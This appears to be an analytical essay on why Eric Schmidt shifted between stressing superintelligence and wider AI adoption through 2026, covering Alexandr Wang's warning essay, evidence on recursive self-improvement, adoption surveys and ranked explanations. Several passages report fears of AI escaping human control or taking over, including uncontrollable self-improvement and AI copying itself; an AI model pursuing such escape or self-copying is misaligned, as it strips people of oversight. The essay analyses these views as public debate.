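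Alexandr Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer for more than a year, responded two days after the proof appeared. He posted an essay on X titled "Superintelligence is Arriving" (Sola, *La superintelligence arrive*, 2026). He wrote that the models were "clearly going to be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research". He described the proof as completed "with the help of an alien mind that we don't understand" and said that how humanity acted over the next year would have great consequences (Lichtenberg, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, 2026).

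His main fear was loss of control. He found it hard to imagine people controlling either "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement" or a system a thousand times more capable than humans in every field (quoted in Giella, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, 2026). He also worried that research could move too fast for people to understand or monitor (Kanchwala, *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*, 2026).

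Wang attacked what he called lazy thinking in his own industry, the view that superintelligence is inevitable and the only problem is how to build it safely. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," he wrote. After a hostile reaction from commentators on the left and right, he added, "What I am saying is this path is not inevitable." The title and this reply are consistent if he was forecasting what would happen unless the companies changed course. He was less clear about whether the better course leads to a superintelligence that people control or to none.

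The March 2025 paper that Wang wrote with Hendrycks and Schmidt had already set its limit at AI research done without people, and had warned that a state might lose control of what it built, so neither idea was new to him in 2026. Under MAIM, the 2025 proposal, rival states were supposed to restrain one another by threatening sabotage. In the passages of the 2026 essay that Lichtenberg and Giella quote, the threat is to humanity from its machines, and Wang appeals to the leaders of AI companies to choose differently. He had little reason to make that appeal if he still thought that Chinese hackers or missiles would provide the restraint.

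Wang wrote that the remaining obstacles were "no longer intelligence; they are domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". This is surprising because Narayanan and Kapoor had named much the same obstacles in 2025 and concluded from them that transformation would take decades, while Wang gave humanity a year to act. He presumably thinks that a system able to automate AI research will soon overcome these obstacles too, a point on which the two sides have disagreed from the start.

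Meta's proposed remedy drew on the argument for wider use of existing AI. Wang pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had called for all laboratories to use the vast majority of their computing power for serving customers rather than for recursive self-improvement. Schmidt and Xu had recommended wider use in 2025 because it would help ordinary people and keep America competitive with China. For Zuckerberg, it was also a way to slow recursive self-improvement, since chips that are serving customers are not available to train new models.

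The proposal suits a company with billions of users and would be hard for outsiders to check. It may also leave plenty for research. Meta expected to spend $135 billion to $145 billion on capital investment in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure. If nine-tenths of that served customers, the remaining tenth would be about $14 billion.

Zuckerberg wanted to spread superintelligence as well as today's AI. In an August essay, he had argued that the safest future was for companies to deliver it to everyone, because concentrated power was the greater danger. That is nearly the opposite of the March 2025 plan, in which governments would keep the most dangerous models away from terrorists. Wang, who worked for Zuckerberg, praised his safety efforts, and it is hard to see how Wang could still fully support the nonproliferation chapter he had signed.

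### Schmidt's six months

Schmidt's own turn began at his think tank's AI+ Expo in Washington in May, a week after DeepSeek released its V4 model. In CEOInterviews' transcript, *Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2026), he says that a year earlier he had thought China was one to two years behind, but that current analysis put it within six months. He says he had worked hard for chip export controls and thought they had succeeded for a time, but that Chinese engineers were now getting close to the best American models by using clever software on slower Huawei chips. A clip of these remarks spread in China in June, and IT之家's *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源* (2026) confirmed that it came from the May event.

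His recollection does not quite match what he said at the time. In November 2024 he told Bloomberg that China had caught up or was very close, so his estimate of the gap must have widened by spring 2025 before it narrowed again. From May 2026 he kept to the same figure, repeating it in a conversation with the economist Alan Blinder, which ZN.ua's *«Китай у ШІ відстає від нас лише на пів року»* reported on 1 July, and again in October.

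In June 2025 he had also used a six-month gap in a hypothetical example of a rival that might bomb American data centres. By May 2026 he thought this was the actual gap between the United States and China, which by his own earlier reasoning put the two countries in the dangerous position.

In May he talked about agreements instead of bombs. He described Anthropic's latest model as the first of a series that could carry out cyberattacks, and wondered whether everyone with such models could meet and accept limits. The difficulty, he said, is that each party can sign and then break the agreement once it has something better in development. He compared this to OPEC, the group of oil exporters, whose members agree to limit production and are then tempted to cheat. An AI agreement may be harder to enforce than OPEC's, because a better model can stay inside a data centre, while extra oil eventually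 has to travel on ships that people can count. This is presumably why the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked for tools first.

Open models make such an agreement even harder. Schmidt said he liked having a real competitor but disliked China's effort to spread powerful open-source AI around the world, because nobody controls it afterwards and someone could add dangerous abilities to a Chinese model and use it for terrorism. Five months earlier, in Time, he had said he wanted the United States to regain the lead in open-source AI. Both worries are reasonable, but addressing one makes the other worse.

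On 22 October he told the Masters of Scale summit in San Francisco that the gap between American and Chinese AI had shrunk to about six months, that China had the advantage in cost and speed of deployment, and that most countries would end up using Chinese models, according to China Daily's *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026). He also said that the contest was not zero-sum, that China was not America's enemy, and that the two countries should talk and cooperate. China Daily is owned by the Chinese state and had good reason to select his friendlier remarks, but they are still believable, because in his March interview he had called China a competitor and "not enemy".

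The prediction about Chinese models belongs to the diffusion framing. If most of the world builds its products on models from Alibaba and DeepSeek, China gains influence even if an American laboratory is half a year ahead. Sullivan and Feldman had described this situation in January, in which superintelligence is possible and breakthroughs are easy to copy. If China was racing, they advised staying at the frontier while building up defences. Schmidt's talk of cooperation goes beyond that advice. It also differs sharply from what he told Congress in April 2025, that America had to reach superintelligence first.

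Meanwhile, Schmidt was giving businesses advice that assumed rapid adoption. He told Norges Bank's Nicolai Tangen that a company with 10,000 employees probably had a couple of thousand it did not need, because AI could take over coordinating everyone else (Fore, *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt worked 60-hour weeks*, 2026). In May he had expected growth to produce labour shortages. In July he had joined more than 200 economists and technology leaders in warning that AI could reshape the world economy (Sunil, *Nobel Prize winners, former Google CEO sound alarm on AI*, 2026).

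Fore also reported that Schmidt owned roughly 1% of Anthropic, which would be worth about $20 billion at the $2 trillion valuation the company hoped for in its public offering. He therefore had a large personal interest in frontier AI while speaking about its dangers and competition, and in any law that Amodei got passed.

Schmidt's explanation for the public's hostility had also changed. In August 2025 he and Xu had blamed Silicon Valley's obsession with AGI and expected useful products to win people over. After the November 2026 elections, in which candidates heard much anger about data centres, he told Axios that "our industry does a terrible job of marketing our benefits". TechRadar's *Google's former CEO thinks AI has a marketing problem* replied that millions of people had used these products and could like them while still disliking their effects. This is also a fair objection to the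 2025 essay, since more than a year of wider use had not produced the enthusiasm he and Xu had expected.

A user then posted the clip about self-improvement on X on 29 November. According to the post, which Mark reproduced in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (2026), Schmidt called the resulting gains in intelligence "so shocking, I can't keep up with it" and said, "It's occurring now, this month." The post does not give the event or date of the recording, so "this month" may not mean November.

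Taken at face value, this reverses what he said in March, but he was using a much stricter definition then. If he was now counting AI that helps people build the next AI, he had gone back to the looser definition he used in April 2025, and part of the reversal is a change of definition. His astonishment is probably genuine, since he had spent all year describing the end of his own trade as a programmer.

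### Had AI research sped up?

In October, Google DeepMind published the best evidence on this question, reporting no significant speedup in its own AI progress. Its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed one Gemini 4 model's unusually strong score to more computing power and investment in the organisation. Its chief later seemed to contradict this evidence.

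The programming figures show how AI could do so much of the work without speeding up the work overall. According to 凤凰网, by September AI wrote most of the code in 91.3% of DeepMind's code changes, but only 11.9% went through with fewer than three rounds of human instruction. In the other 88.1%, people still set the direction, corrected mistakes or rewrote important parts.

The same article explains the limit with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, the whole project speeds up by

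1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose that half of a project's time goes on writing code and designing algorithms, and the rest on waiting for training runs and new chips. If AI does the first half a thousand times faster, the project still takes just over half as long as before. The tenfold acceleration that Hendrycks and colleagues assumed in 2025 would require AI to speed up more than nine-tenths of the work. AI could do this, particularly if it also chooses better experiments and needs fewer of them, but writing nearly all the code is not enough.

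On 29 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's new chief, credited recursive self-improvement for the recent jump in Gemini's abilities and the faster pace of releases. He meant that earlier models had helped design, develop and test later ones. His claim conflicts with the October report, perhaps partly because the report's programming data stopped in September. He also had a reputation to repair, because in August the research firm SemiAnalysis had written that DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory (DeepTech深科技, *Gemini为什么突然又行了？*, 2026).

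The two statements can also both be true. AI may be adding effort only about as fast as the problems get harder, which Bostrom's equation allows. Progress would then stay steady where it would otherwise have slowed, and self-improvement would be a major cause of DeepMind's gains without setting off an explosion. In the early stage of a takeoff, the rate of progress would itself keep rising, and a few months of strong gains are not enough to show that.

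虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese survey of the research up to 21 November, applies a stricter test. An improvement has to last beyond a single task, and the improved system has to help improve itself again. The author found partial successes by that standard. One agent ran for eight days and found seven improvements to the software around its model, and another raised its score on a difficult programming test from 60% to 85.6%, but neither agent changed its underlying model. In experiments where models edited their own weights, a 27-billion-parameter model got better at mathematics over eight rounds, while smaller ones gained nothing or got worse.

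Forecasters nevertheless shortened their timelines in November, after the evaluation group METR published a report on AI research. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected their reactions. Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, thought that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. A year earlier, members of the *AI 2027* team had been moving their dates later. Many others were sceptical, including the futurist Ramez Naam in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026).

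### Adoption, profits and the missing quadrant

Surveys from the same months give the diffusion side strong evidence that using AI is not the same as gaining from it. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, an annual collection of statistics, had the highest adoption figure, at 88% of organisations, according to Fudan University's summary. The US Census Bureau, which surveys businesses of every size, found a much lower share. Gallup asked American employees how often they used AI at work, and the consultancy McKinsey asked companies whether AI had affected their operating profit.

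| Survey | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Index, 2026 | Organisations that use AI | 88% |
| Census Bureau, reported in December 2026 | US businesses that use AI | About 25%; above 60% in computing and publishing |
| Gallup, third quarter of 2026 | US employees who use AI at work | 53% at least a few times a year; 16% daily |
| McKinsey, August 2026 | Companies reporting any effect on operating profit | 37%, no higher than before |

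The gap between 88% and 25% is probably mostly because the surveys reached different respondents. A large company counts as a user if one department uses AI, and most American businesses are small. Gallup's figures are more informative because they separate people who have tried AI at work from people who rely on it. Fewer than a third of those who used AI at work used it every day.

McKinsey's result is the hardest to reconcile with an imminent transformation. The models of August 2026 were far better than those of a year earlier, yet the share of companies that could see an effect on profit had not grown, as we would expect at this stage from Ding's history. But profit is an imperfect measure, because if every firm in an industry saves money with AI and competition forces them all to cut prices, customers gain and profits stay the same.

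The figures are also a poor guide to the danger that worried Wang, because a laboratory could automate its own research while three-quarters of American businesses used no AI. The figures are more relevant to whether the race can continue, because, as Sekhon admitted, the companies were spending money that their customers had not yet provided. The Nasdaq share index lost all its gains for 2026 in the week of Wang's essay.

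Narayanan and Kapoor adjusted their position in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI", published with Rishi Bommasani on 10 November. It looks for a middle ground between people who expect superintelligence to remake society and people who defend the status quo. All three writers call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they still argue that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects.

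They now take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, though they do not assume that this will lead to superintelligence. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had not expected such self-improvement soon, so the diffusion side had also moved, though less than Schmidt. They also describe a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and what it can do on open-ended ones. The Riemann proof, which appeared ten days later, fits that description because proofs can be checked. But mathematicians had tried and failed to prove the theorem for 167 years, which suggests that AI may be able to do more on checkable tasks than most people had supposed.

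They advise reforming institutions and strengthening society's resilience, which they call the most neglected defence against AI's risks. After Mythos, resilience would include repairing vulnerable software before attackers reach it, a job for thousands of ordinary engineers in hospitals, banks and power companies. Amodei's waiting period would give those engineers more time, but it would do little good if they didn't use it to make the repairs.

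## What caused the changes of emphasis

Between 2016 and 2026, Schmidt addressed very different audiences about AI, and many of the forecasts he gave them came from other people. The table marks those forecasts "attributed". A dash means he wrote or spoke alone, or that no forecast or recommendation is on record.

| Date | Outlet or occasion | Audience | Co-author | Timeline | Main recommendation |
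|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | Fortune essay | Business readers | Sebastian Thrun | – | Stop worrying and enjoy AI's benefits |
| February 2017 | Security conference, San Francisco | Security professionals | – | Own: general AI decades away | Concentrate on near-term benefits |
| November 2017 | CNAS summit | Defence officials and analysts | – | Own: no superintelligence in the next few years | National strategy, research money, visas |
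| August 2020 | Essay on China and AI | Policy readers | Graham Allison | – | Beat China in applying AI |
| March 2021 | NSCAI final report | Congress and the White House | 14 other commissioners | Commission's draft: AGI decades away | Talent, chips, research, use by government |
| November 2021 | *The Age of AI* | General readers | Henry Kissinger, Daniel Huttenlocher | Attributed: experts disagree whether AGI is possible | Talks between major powers on limits |
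| November 2024 | *Genesis* | General readers | Kissinger, Craig Mundie | Superintelligence, no date | Prepare for it; teach machines human morality |
| December 2024 | ABC interview | Television viewers | – | – | Be ready to unplug self-improving AI |
| March 2025 | *Superintelligence Strategy* | National security officials | Dan Hendrycks, Alexandr Wang | Attributed: researchers anticipate superintelligence, no date | Deter bids for monopoly |
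| 9 April 2025 | House hearing | Legislators | – | Attributed to the industry, himself included: superintelligence within a decade | Get there first; build power plants |
| 8 July 2025 | RAISE Summit, Paris | AI industry | – | Own: superintelligence within a decade. Attributed: world transformed in 2 to 6 years | Urgent government policy on safety |
| 26 July 2025 | World AI Conference, Shanghai | Chinese officials and companies | – | – | Agree limits with China |
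| 19 August 2025 | New York Times essay | Newspaper readers | Selina Xu | AGI's date uncertain | Use existing AI more widely |
| September 2025 | All-In Summit | Investors and founders | – | No date; steps to AGI unsolved | Compete in everyday products and pursue AGI |
| Autumn 2025 | Conference in Saudi Arabia | Investors and officials | – | Attributed: superintelligence in 3 to 4 years. Own: longer | Other countries should work with American firms |
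| 1 December 2025 | Harvard forum | Students | – | Attributed: self-improvement in 2 years. Own: 4 | Limit autonomous AI; fund open models |
| 11 December 2025 | Time essay | General readers | – | – | Compete on all fronts |
| 11 December 2025 | Stanford essay | Economists and policymakers | – | Attributed: superintelligence in 2 to 5 years | Be wary of the builders' consensus |
| 6 March 2026 | Fortune column | Business readers | – | – | Technology companies should supply their own power |
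| March 2026 | Abundance Summit | Entrepreneurs and investors | – | Attributed: superintelligence in 2 to 3 years | Win the race; build far more power |
| May 2026 | AI+ Expo | Washington policy circles | – | – | Explore agreed limits on dangerous models |
| October 2026 | Masters of Scale summit | Business leaders | – | – | Talk and cooperate with China |
| November 2026 | Undated clip posted on X | Unknown | – | Own: self-improvement "occurring now" | – |

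Schmidt's views changed three times. Between 2017 and 2024, he came to take superintelligence seriously. In August 2025 he put wider use of existing AI first, but by March 2026 he again thought it fine for America to concentrate on superintelligence. These changes may not all have the same cause.

### News about AI

If news about AI caused Schmidt's changes of emphasis, each change should follow a result that surprised him and be in the direction that result supported. The change between 2017 and 2024 fits well, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in that period. The change in 2026 fits too, because Schmidt had just watched AI surpass his skills as a programmer.

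New technical evidence does not explain the August 2025 change well. Schmidt and Xu's main evidence of technical doubt in their essay that month was the AAAI survey, which was public four days before Schmidt's March paper appeared. The passages of the essay quoted in New Savanna also include newer evidence, but it concerns money and China. Meta's signing bonuses and xAI's losses had been in the news since June, and the scenes from Shanghai date from July.

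GPT-5 came out twelve days before Schmidt and Xu's essay, and Horowitz and Kahn attributed the change of emphasis to the model's reception. In the text that Vandenbroeck reposted, they note that Schmidt had said at the start of the summer that AI wasn't hyped enough, and they count him among the proponents of AGI who then tempered their enthusiasm. The dates are consistent with this explanation, but other people were making the essay's argument before GPT-5's release. Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025), published on 21 July, described AI as a long effort to get useful tools into classrooms, battlefields, factories and start-ups. The Center Square's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), published on 30 July, has nearly the same headline as Schmidt and Xu's essay.

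Schmidt's own forecasts also seem to depend on what AI builders tell him. According to The Sociable, he said at Harvard in December 2025 that people in San Francisco expected self-improvement in two years and "I double that to four years", so the four-year estimate was his own. In Paris that July he had also doubled the builders' figure, from three years to six, though that forecast was for the transformation of the world, not self-improvement. If he usually does this, a one-year change in their forecasts moves his by two years. The builders' forecasts, as he reported them, got shorter between autumn 2025 and March 2026, which fits his return to superintelligence. He reported no clear lengthening around August that would explain the essay.

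### What he saw China doing

China has influenced Schmidt's emphasis before. *The Bridge Builder*, a 2022 profile in The Wire China, found it unclear why he had turned so fully to the technology rivalry with China, but suggested that China's stated goals had affected him a lot. When the magazine asked him about it, he cited Beijing's ambition to dominate AI, quantum computing and robotics.

If China also prompted the August essay, he should have learned something new about China shortly before it, and his emphasis should have lasted as long as his new view of China. The first condition holds. He was in Shanghai 24 days before the essay appeared, and in September he said he had not expected China to concentrate on applications. He never described GPT-5 as a similar surprise.

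The Shanghai visit gave Schmidt material for an essay about AI applications, but he was still concerned about superintelligence. Writing for the Chinese outlet TMTPost, zhangxinyue (2025) reports that he praised Chinese robotics and also urged the two countries to align their values in the age of "superintelligence". According to Yicai Global's *Google Ex-CEO Eric Schmidt Urges Global Cooperation on AI Rules* (2025), he wanted them to settle whether AI should be allowed to control weapons, copy itself or learn autonomously.

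He may also have misread what he saw. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, replied to his essay and to a similar one by Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre. CSET's researchers agreed that American companies focus too narrowly on large language models, but argued that China had not reduced its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI. They said it was following several routes, including brain-inspired systems and embodied AI, which learns by acting in the physical world. Several leading Chinese scientists think the embodied route is the most promising. If they are right, a factory robot can be both an application and a step towards AGI, and a visitor who saw one at a trade fair could not tell which purpose mattered more to Beijing.

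The second condition is not met, because Schmidt's judgement of America's focus on superintelligence changed while his view of China stayed the same. In December 2025 and March 2026 he still described China as more interested in applications than in superintelligence. China therefore explains the August essay well, but does not explain his later change of judgement well.

### Writing for an audience

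Robert Entman, a communication scholar, gave the standard definition of framing in *Framing* (1993). To frame a subject is to select some aspects of it and make them more noticeable, in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. Entman stressed that framing also includes what is left out. Schmidt's March and August texts differ in the problem they define, the cause they give, the moral judgement they make and the remedy they propose.

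| | March 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | A bid for AI dominance could start a war or escape control | America is missing the benefits of existing AI |
| Cause | Rivalry between states | Silicon Valley's fixation on AGI |
| Judgement | Reckless | Wasteful and alienating |
| Remedy | Deterrence | Wider use |

A writer could believe both columns. If Schmidt chose between them to suit his audience, his emphasis should differ between audiences within a few weeks but stay much the same for similar audiences over several years.

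In April 2025 he told Congress that America had to reach superintelligence first. In July he said in Shanghai that he was optimistic about building trust from the ground up, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *How can China and the US shape the future of AI together* (2025).

Eric Schmidt's Harvard forum and his Time essay were only ten days apart. The Harvard Crimson quotes him telling students that there was "no higher duty than to preserve human agency and human freedom", and that this would be a central challenge for all of them. In Time, he wrote about electricity, worker training and small businesses, and proposed no limits on AI. He talked about China's applications and open models on both occasions, so his views had hardly changed, but he put different ones first. The hosts had some influence too, because they had advertised the evening as a discussion of Kissinger's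 ideas (Harvard Institute of Politics, *Kissinger and the Future of AI ft. Eric Schmidt*). They also streamed it publicly, so he was not trying to keep what he told the students from Time's readers.

A second test gives weaker support to the idea that the audience explains the changes of emphasis. Schmidt appeared at Harvard with Graham Allison three times in just over two years, so the audience and the questioner were roughly the same each time. In October 2023 he wanted everyone to understand "how fast this is going to change", according to Harvard Gazette (2023). In November 2024 he said that the United States was falling behind China, which The Harvard Crimson (2024) reported as a shift from his position at an earlier forum. By December 2025 his main warning was about AI that learns on its own. He warned the students each time, but about different things, so the audience explains his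 tone better than his choice of subject.

Tailoring a text for an audience may change what its author thinks. For *"Saying is believing"* (1978), Tory Higgins and William Rholes gave students a description of a man whose behaviour could look good or bad, then asked them to describe him to someone who supposedly liked or disliked him. The students slanted their descriptions to suit the listener, and later remembered the original text with the same slant. Students who knew the listener's opinion but wrote no description showed no such slant in memory. If this carries over to strategists, writing for a different audience and changing one's mind are not clearly separate explanations for a change of emphasis.

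But people often fail to tailor their arguments to their audience even when they should. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, in *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015), asked American liberals to persuade conservatives to support same-sex marriage, and only 9% appealed to conservative values. When they asked conservatives to persuade liberals to make English the official language, 8% appealed to liberal values. Schmidt has a staff and decades of practice, so he is probably much better at this than the volunteers were. Still, the results are a reason to look for evidence of tailoring in each case rather than assume it.

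### Writing with someone else

The subjects Schmidt co-wrote about closely match his co-authors' specialties. He wrote optimistically about AI with Thrun, who built self-driving cars. He wrote about rivalry between great powers with Allison, diplomacy and deterrence with Kissinger, catastrophe with Hendrycks, and China with Xu, a former China reporter.

The March paper shows Hendrycks's influence in several ways. It cites three works with Hendrycks as lead author and none with Schmidt. Hendrycks and his colleagues thank Adam Khoja for close involvement in the paper and Suryansh Mehta for help with the analysis and drafting. Khoja later signed the defence of MAIM, and Schmidt did not. The paper also has long passages on controlling AI's values and on bioterrorism, the usual concerns of the Center for AI Safety. Schmidt wrote the August essay with Xu, who works in his office, so it is probably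 closer to what Schmidt would have written alone.

But Schmidt kept each emphasis when he spoke without his co-authors, which suggests that they didn't cause the changes. He told Congress about superintelligence in April without Hendrycks, and repeated the case for applications in September without Xu. The table lists no co-author after August 2025, so he also returned to superintelligence alone. He presumably chose co-authors who knew about the subjects he already wanted to discuss, which would make his choice of co-author partly a result of the change, not its cause.

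### What Washington was deciding

Co-authorship also does not explain why other people changed emphasis at about the same time. David Sacks rejected a rapid takeoff ten days before the August essay, and Buchanan and the congressional commission changed emphasis in the autumn. More arguments for diffusion followed in September. Semafor's *Chasing AGI could backfire for US, experts say* (2025) reported on one that two analysts had made in Foreign Policy, and RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) proposed an "AI diffusion marathon" instead of a sprint to AGI. Some of these people had probably held such views for years, as Horowitz had, and found that editors now wanted to publish them. Even so, the timing suggests a shared cause, and government policy is a natural candidate.

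If Schmidt was responding to openings in policy, his texts should coincide with official decisions and contain requests that officials could grant. Some of them fit this pattern. At the April 2025 hearing on energy, he asked for power plants. In March 2026, just after President Trump held a gathering about data centres and electricity bills, Schmidt wrote in Fortune that technology companies should secure their own energy.

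Federal policy only partly explains the August essay. It appeared 27 days after the White House published its AI Action Plan, which had a section on adoption and did not mention AGI, an omission The Center Square welcomed. But Foreign Affairs said the same plan treated AI as a contest with one finishing line and one winner. Someone hoping to please the White House that August could therefore have argued for either wider use or a race. The essay was also aimed at Silicon Valley, which can change its priorities without an opening in federal policy.

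The timing of the March 2025 paper does not fit this explanation neatly. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, short timelines, fast takeoffs and decisive strategic advantage became popular ideas in policy circles under the Biden administration. The paper, Schmidt's most detailed statement of these ideas, appeared six weeks after Biden left office. However, it was partly a reply to the new administration's talk of a Manhattan Project.

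### Interests that pay either way

Schmidt would profit from much of what he recommends. The Revolving Door Project, a group that monitors corporate influence on government, used Forbes's figures to put his wealth at $39.2 billion in July 2026. It lists a venture capital firm, the chairmanship of the AI company SandboxAQ and a data-centre business among his interests. Most of these interests do little to explain the changes of emphasis, since Fortune magazine was already reporting his Alphabet shares and AI investments in 2020, five years before the August essay.

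The data-centre company is more relevant because it became publicly known during this period. The Real Deal's *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt-backed firm teams up with Texas land baron* (2025) reported that Bolt Data & Energy, which Schmidt co-founded, had raised $150 million and agreed a partnership with Texas Pacific Land, a large landowner in West Texas. The companies announced this on 17 December 2025. Six days earlier, Schmidt had written in Time that America could consolidate its lead in frontier AI only by solving its energy shortage. The essay's author note mentioned his rocket company and his philanthropy, but not Bolt.

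Schmidt told Blum (2026), in an interview for *Google ex-CEO Eric Schmidt jumps into the AI data center business*, that Bolt would help to meet "virtually infinite demand for compute". Bolt plans to start with a gigawatt of capacity powered by natural gas and grow to ten. It also plans to generate its own power, whereas most data centres buy theirs from the grid. At the $50 billion per gigawatt that Schmidt quoted in March 2026, ten gigawatts would cost $500 billion. His Fortune column that month recommended almost exactly what Bolt sells. He signed it as Bolt's co-founder and chairman, so readers could take his interest into account.

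None of this explains a move from one framing to the other. Suppose that Schmidt's businesses gain an amount S when people believe that superintelligence is near, and an amount D when they believe that everyone should use existing AI. His financial reason to switch to the diffusion framing is

D − S

A data centre needs electricity whether it trains a new model or serves customers, so the difference between S and D is probably small for Bolt, even if his interest is large enough to make both enormous. That interest can explain why he asked for more power in December 2024, April and July 2025, and March 2026, but not why his emphasis kept changing.

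One complication is that an interest can provide the motive for a change of emphasis while something else determines its timing. If investors stopped believing in superintelligence after GPT-5, for example, S would fall, and a data-centre owner would have a reason to promote uses of existing AI, such as in hospitals. Another is that some assets gain more from one framing than the other. Schmidt's stake of roughly 1% in Anthropic presumably gains more from faith in frontier models than from complaints about them, which fits his emphasis in 2026. But the August essay criticised the industry for building "at all cost", and a frontier investor and future seller of data-centre power would have little financial reason to publish that.

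### The charge that talk of AGI serves its speakers

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, makes a more serious criticism, which could hold even if everyone was sincere and nobody switched for money. It argues that AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments". Because AGI could supposedly solve almost any problem, its promise can justify almost any harm or expense. The institute cites Schmidt, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate by saying that people are not organised to solve climate change anyway, while AGI might solve it. In the institute's view, the promise also keeps investment flowing to the few companies with the most data and chips, and gives governments an excuse not to deal with the harm that existing systems do. It adds that warnings about extinction help the same companies by also making their product seem immensely powerful.

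James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, calls such forecasts "politics masked as predictions". In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) argues that builders who warn of catastrophe make themselves the indispensable guardians against it, a role that, conveniently for them, requires huge investment and little regulation. Meanwhile, warehouse workers whose movements are monitored by algorithms get less attention. These effects could occur even if every forecaster were honest, so proof of Schmidt's sincerity would not answer O'Sullivan's criticism.

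Defenders of the forecasts can reply that a claim may benefit the person who makes it and still be true. AI Now supported its scepticism with the AAAI survey and the view that AI can only remix what people have made. Both arguments concern whether AGI will come, and showing who profits from a forecast doesn't settle either. People also make these forecasts against their own interests, as the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" probably did. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang may have been wrong about superintelligence, but their March paper proposed regulation that would cost AI companies money: mandatory government tests of safeguards, presumed partial liability for developers whose systems help terrorists, and possibly a tax on AI services to share the gains from automation.

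The criticism has a different weakness as an explanation of Schmidt's changes, because it would fit anything he could have written. If optimism about AGI and fear of it both help the industry, so does an essay that urges every business to use AI. The criticism explains why newspapers, investors and congressional committees keep asking for his forecasts much better than it explains why he changed the subject in August 2025.

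### Ranking the explanations

The dates support the explanations in roughly this order.

| Explanation | Towards superintelligence, 2017 to 2024 | Towards wider use, August 2025 | Back to superintelligence, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. News about AI | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| 2. What China was doing | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| 3. Audience | Weak | Moderate | Moderate |
| 4. Co-author | Moderate | Moderate | None |
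| 5. Government policy | Weak | Moderate | Weak |
| 6. Commercial interest | Weak | Weak | Weak to moderate |

News about AI ranks first because it fits two of the three changes, including the longest. China is rated low in the first column because Beijing's ambitions explain why Schmidt became worried about rivalry but not why he came to expect superintelligence. Audience ranks above co-author mainly because in December 2025 he wrote and spoke alone and still varied his emphasis within ten days. The order of the remaining causes is uncertain. For the August essay alone, China would rank first and news about AI near the bottom.

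In the most important comparison, the public record cannot separate the effect of Schmidt's audience from that of his co-authors. In March he wrote for security officials with two people from the AI field, and in August he wrote for newspaper readers with Xu, a China specialist. The subject changed too. Xu's influence is also hard to separate from China's, because Xu knew the country well and the essay describes what "we saw" in Shanghai. The Action Plan, the Shanghai conference and GPT-5 all came within 16 days, so the essay's publication date cannot show which of them mattered.

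A dated draft would help a lot in identifying the cause. If Schmidt and Xu had written most of the text before GPT-5's release on 7 August, the model could have affected only the editing. If they had written it before they flew to Shanghai, the trip would have illustrated their argument rather than caused it.

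## What the writings show about how firmly the authors believed them

A dated draft of the August essay, if one turned up, would not settle whether Schmidt still believed what he had written in March. People can be sincere in two texts on different subjects, and they can drop a belief without telling anyone. The question is also hard to settle because "he never really believed it" can mean at least four things.

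Conviction can mean thinking that superintelligence will very likely come soon. It can mean holding an estimate that does not jump with every model release. It can mean willingness to act on a belief, for instance by investing money or changing jobs. Or it can mean willingness to be proved wrong, which requires making a claim specific enough to be proved false and admitting the error if it is.

People can act on a belief without thinking it likely to be true. Homeowners insure against fire when its probability is well below 1%. People can also commit fully to a belief without holding it for long, as a gambler may stake everything on one horse this week and on another the next. Most people who doubt a strategist's conviction probably mean that the strategist gave the belief a low probability, which is what these writers give the least evidence about.

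### How a small change of belief can reverse the advice

Suppose a government must choose between concentrating on frontier models and concentrating on adoption. The values below are invented for illustration.

| | Superintelligence is near | Superintelligence is not near |
|---|---|---|
| Focus on the frontier | 100 | 5 |
| Focus on adoption | 20 | 40 |

If p is the probability that superintelligence is near, the two policies are worth on average

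frontier: 100p + 5(1 − p)

adoption: 20p + 40(1 − p)

The frontier and adoption are worth the same when p, the probability that superintelligence is near, is 35/115, or about 30%. An adviser who puts the probability at 35% should recommend the frontier, which is worth 38.25 against 33 for adoption. If the estimate falls to 25%, the adviser should recommend adoption, which is worth 35 against 28.75, even though they still take seriously the possibility that superintelligence is near.

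An adviser whose probability stays at 35% should also switch to adoption if the value of winning falls enough. If the adviser learns that China is not trying very hard to build superintelligence, reaching it first might be worth 80 instead of 100, which would raise the threshold to about 37%. This version fits Schmidt's August essay better, because China was the subject on which he had most clearly changed his mind.

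The estimate can also fall as time passes without superintelligence. Suppose that "near" means within five years, that the chance of superintelligence in that period is 35%, and that each year carries the same risk. After one year without it, the chance that it arrives by the original deadline is about 29%, just below the first threshold. The five months between Schmidt's two texts would have lowered the chance only to about 33%, so the passage of time alone would not have brought it below that threshold.

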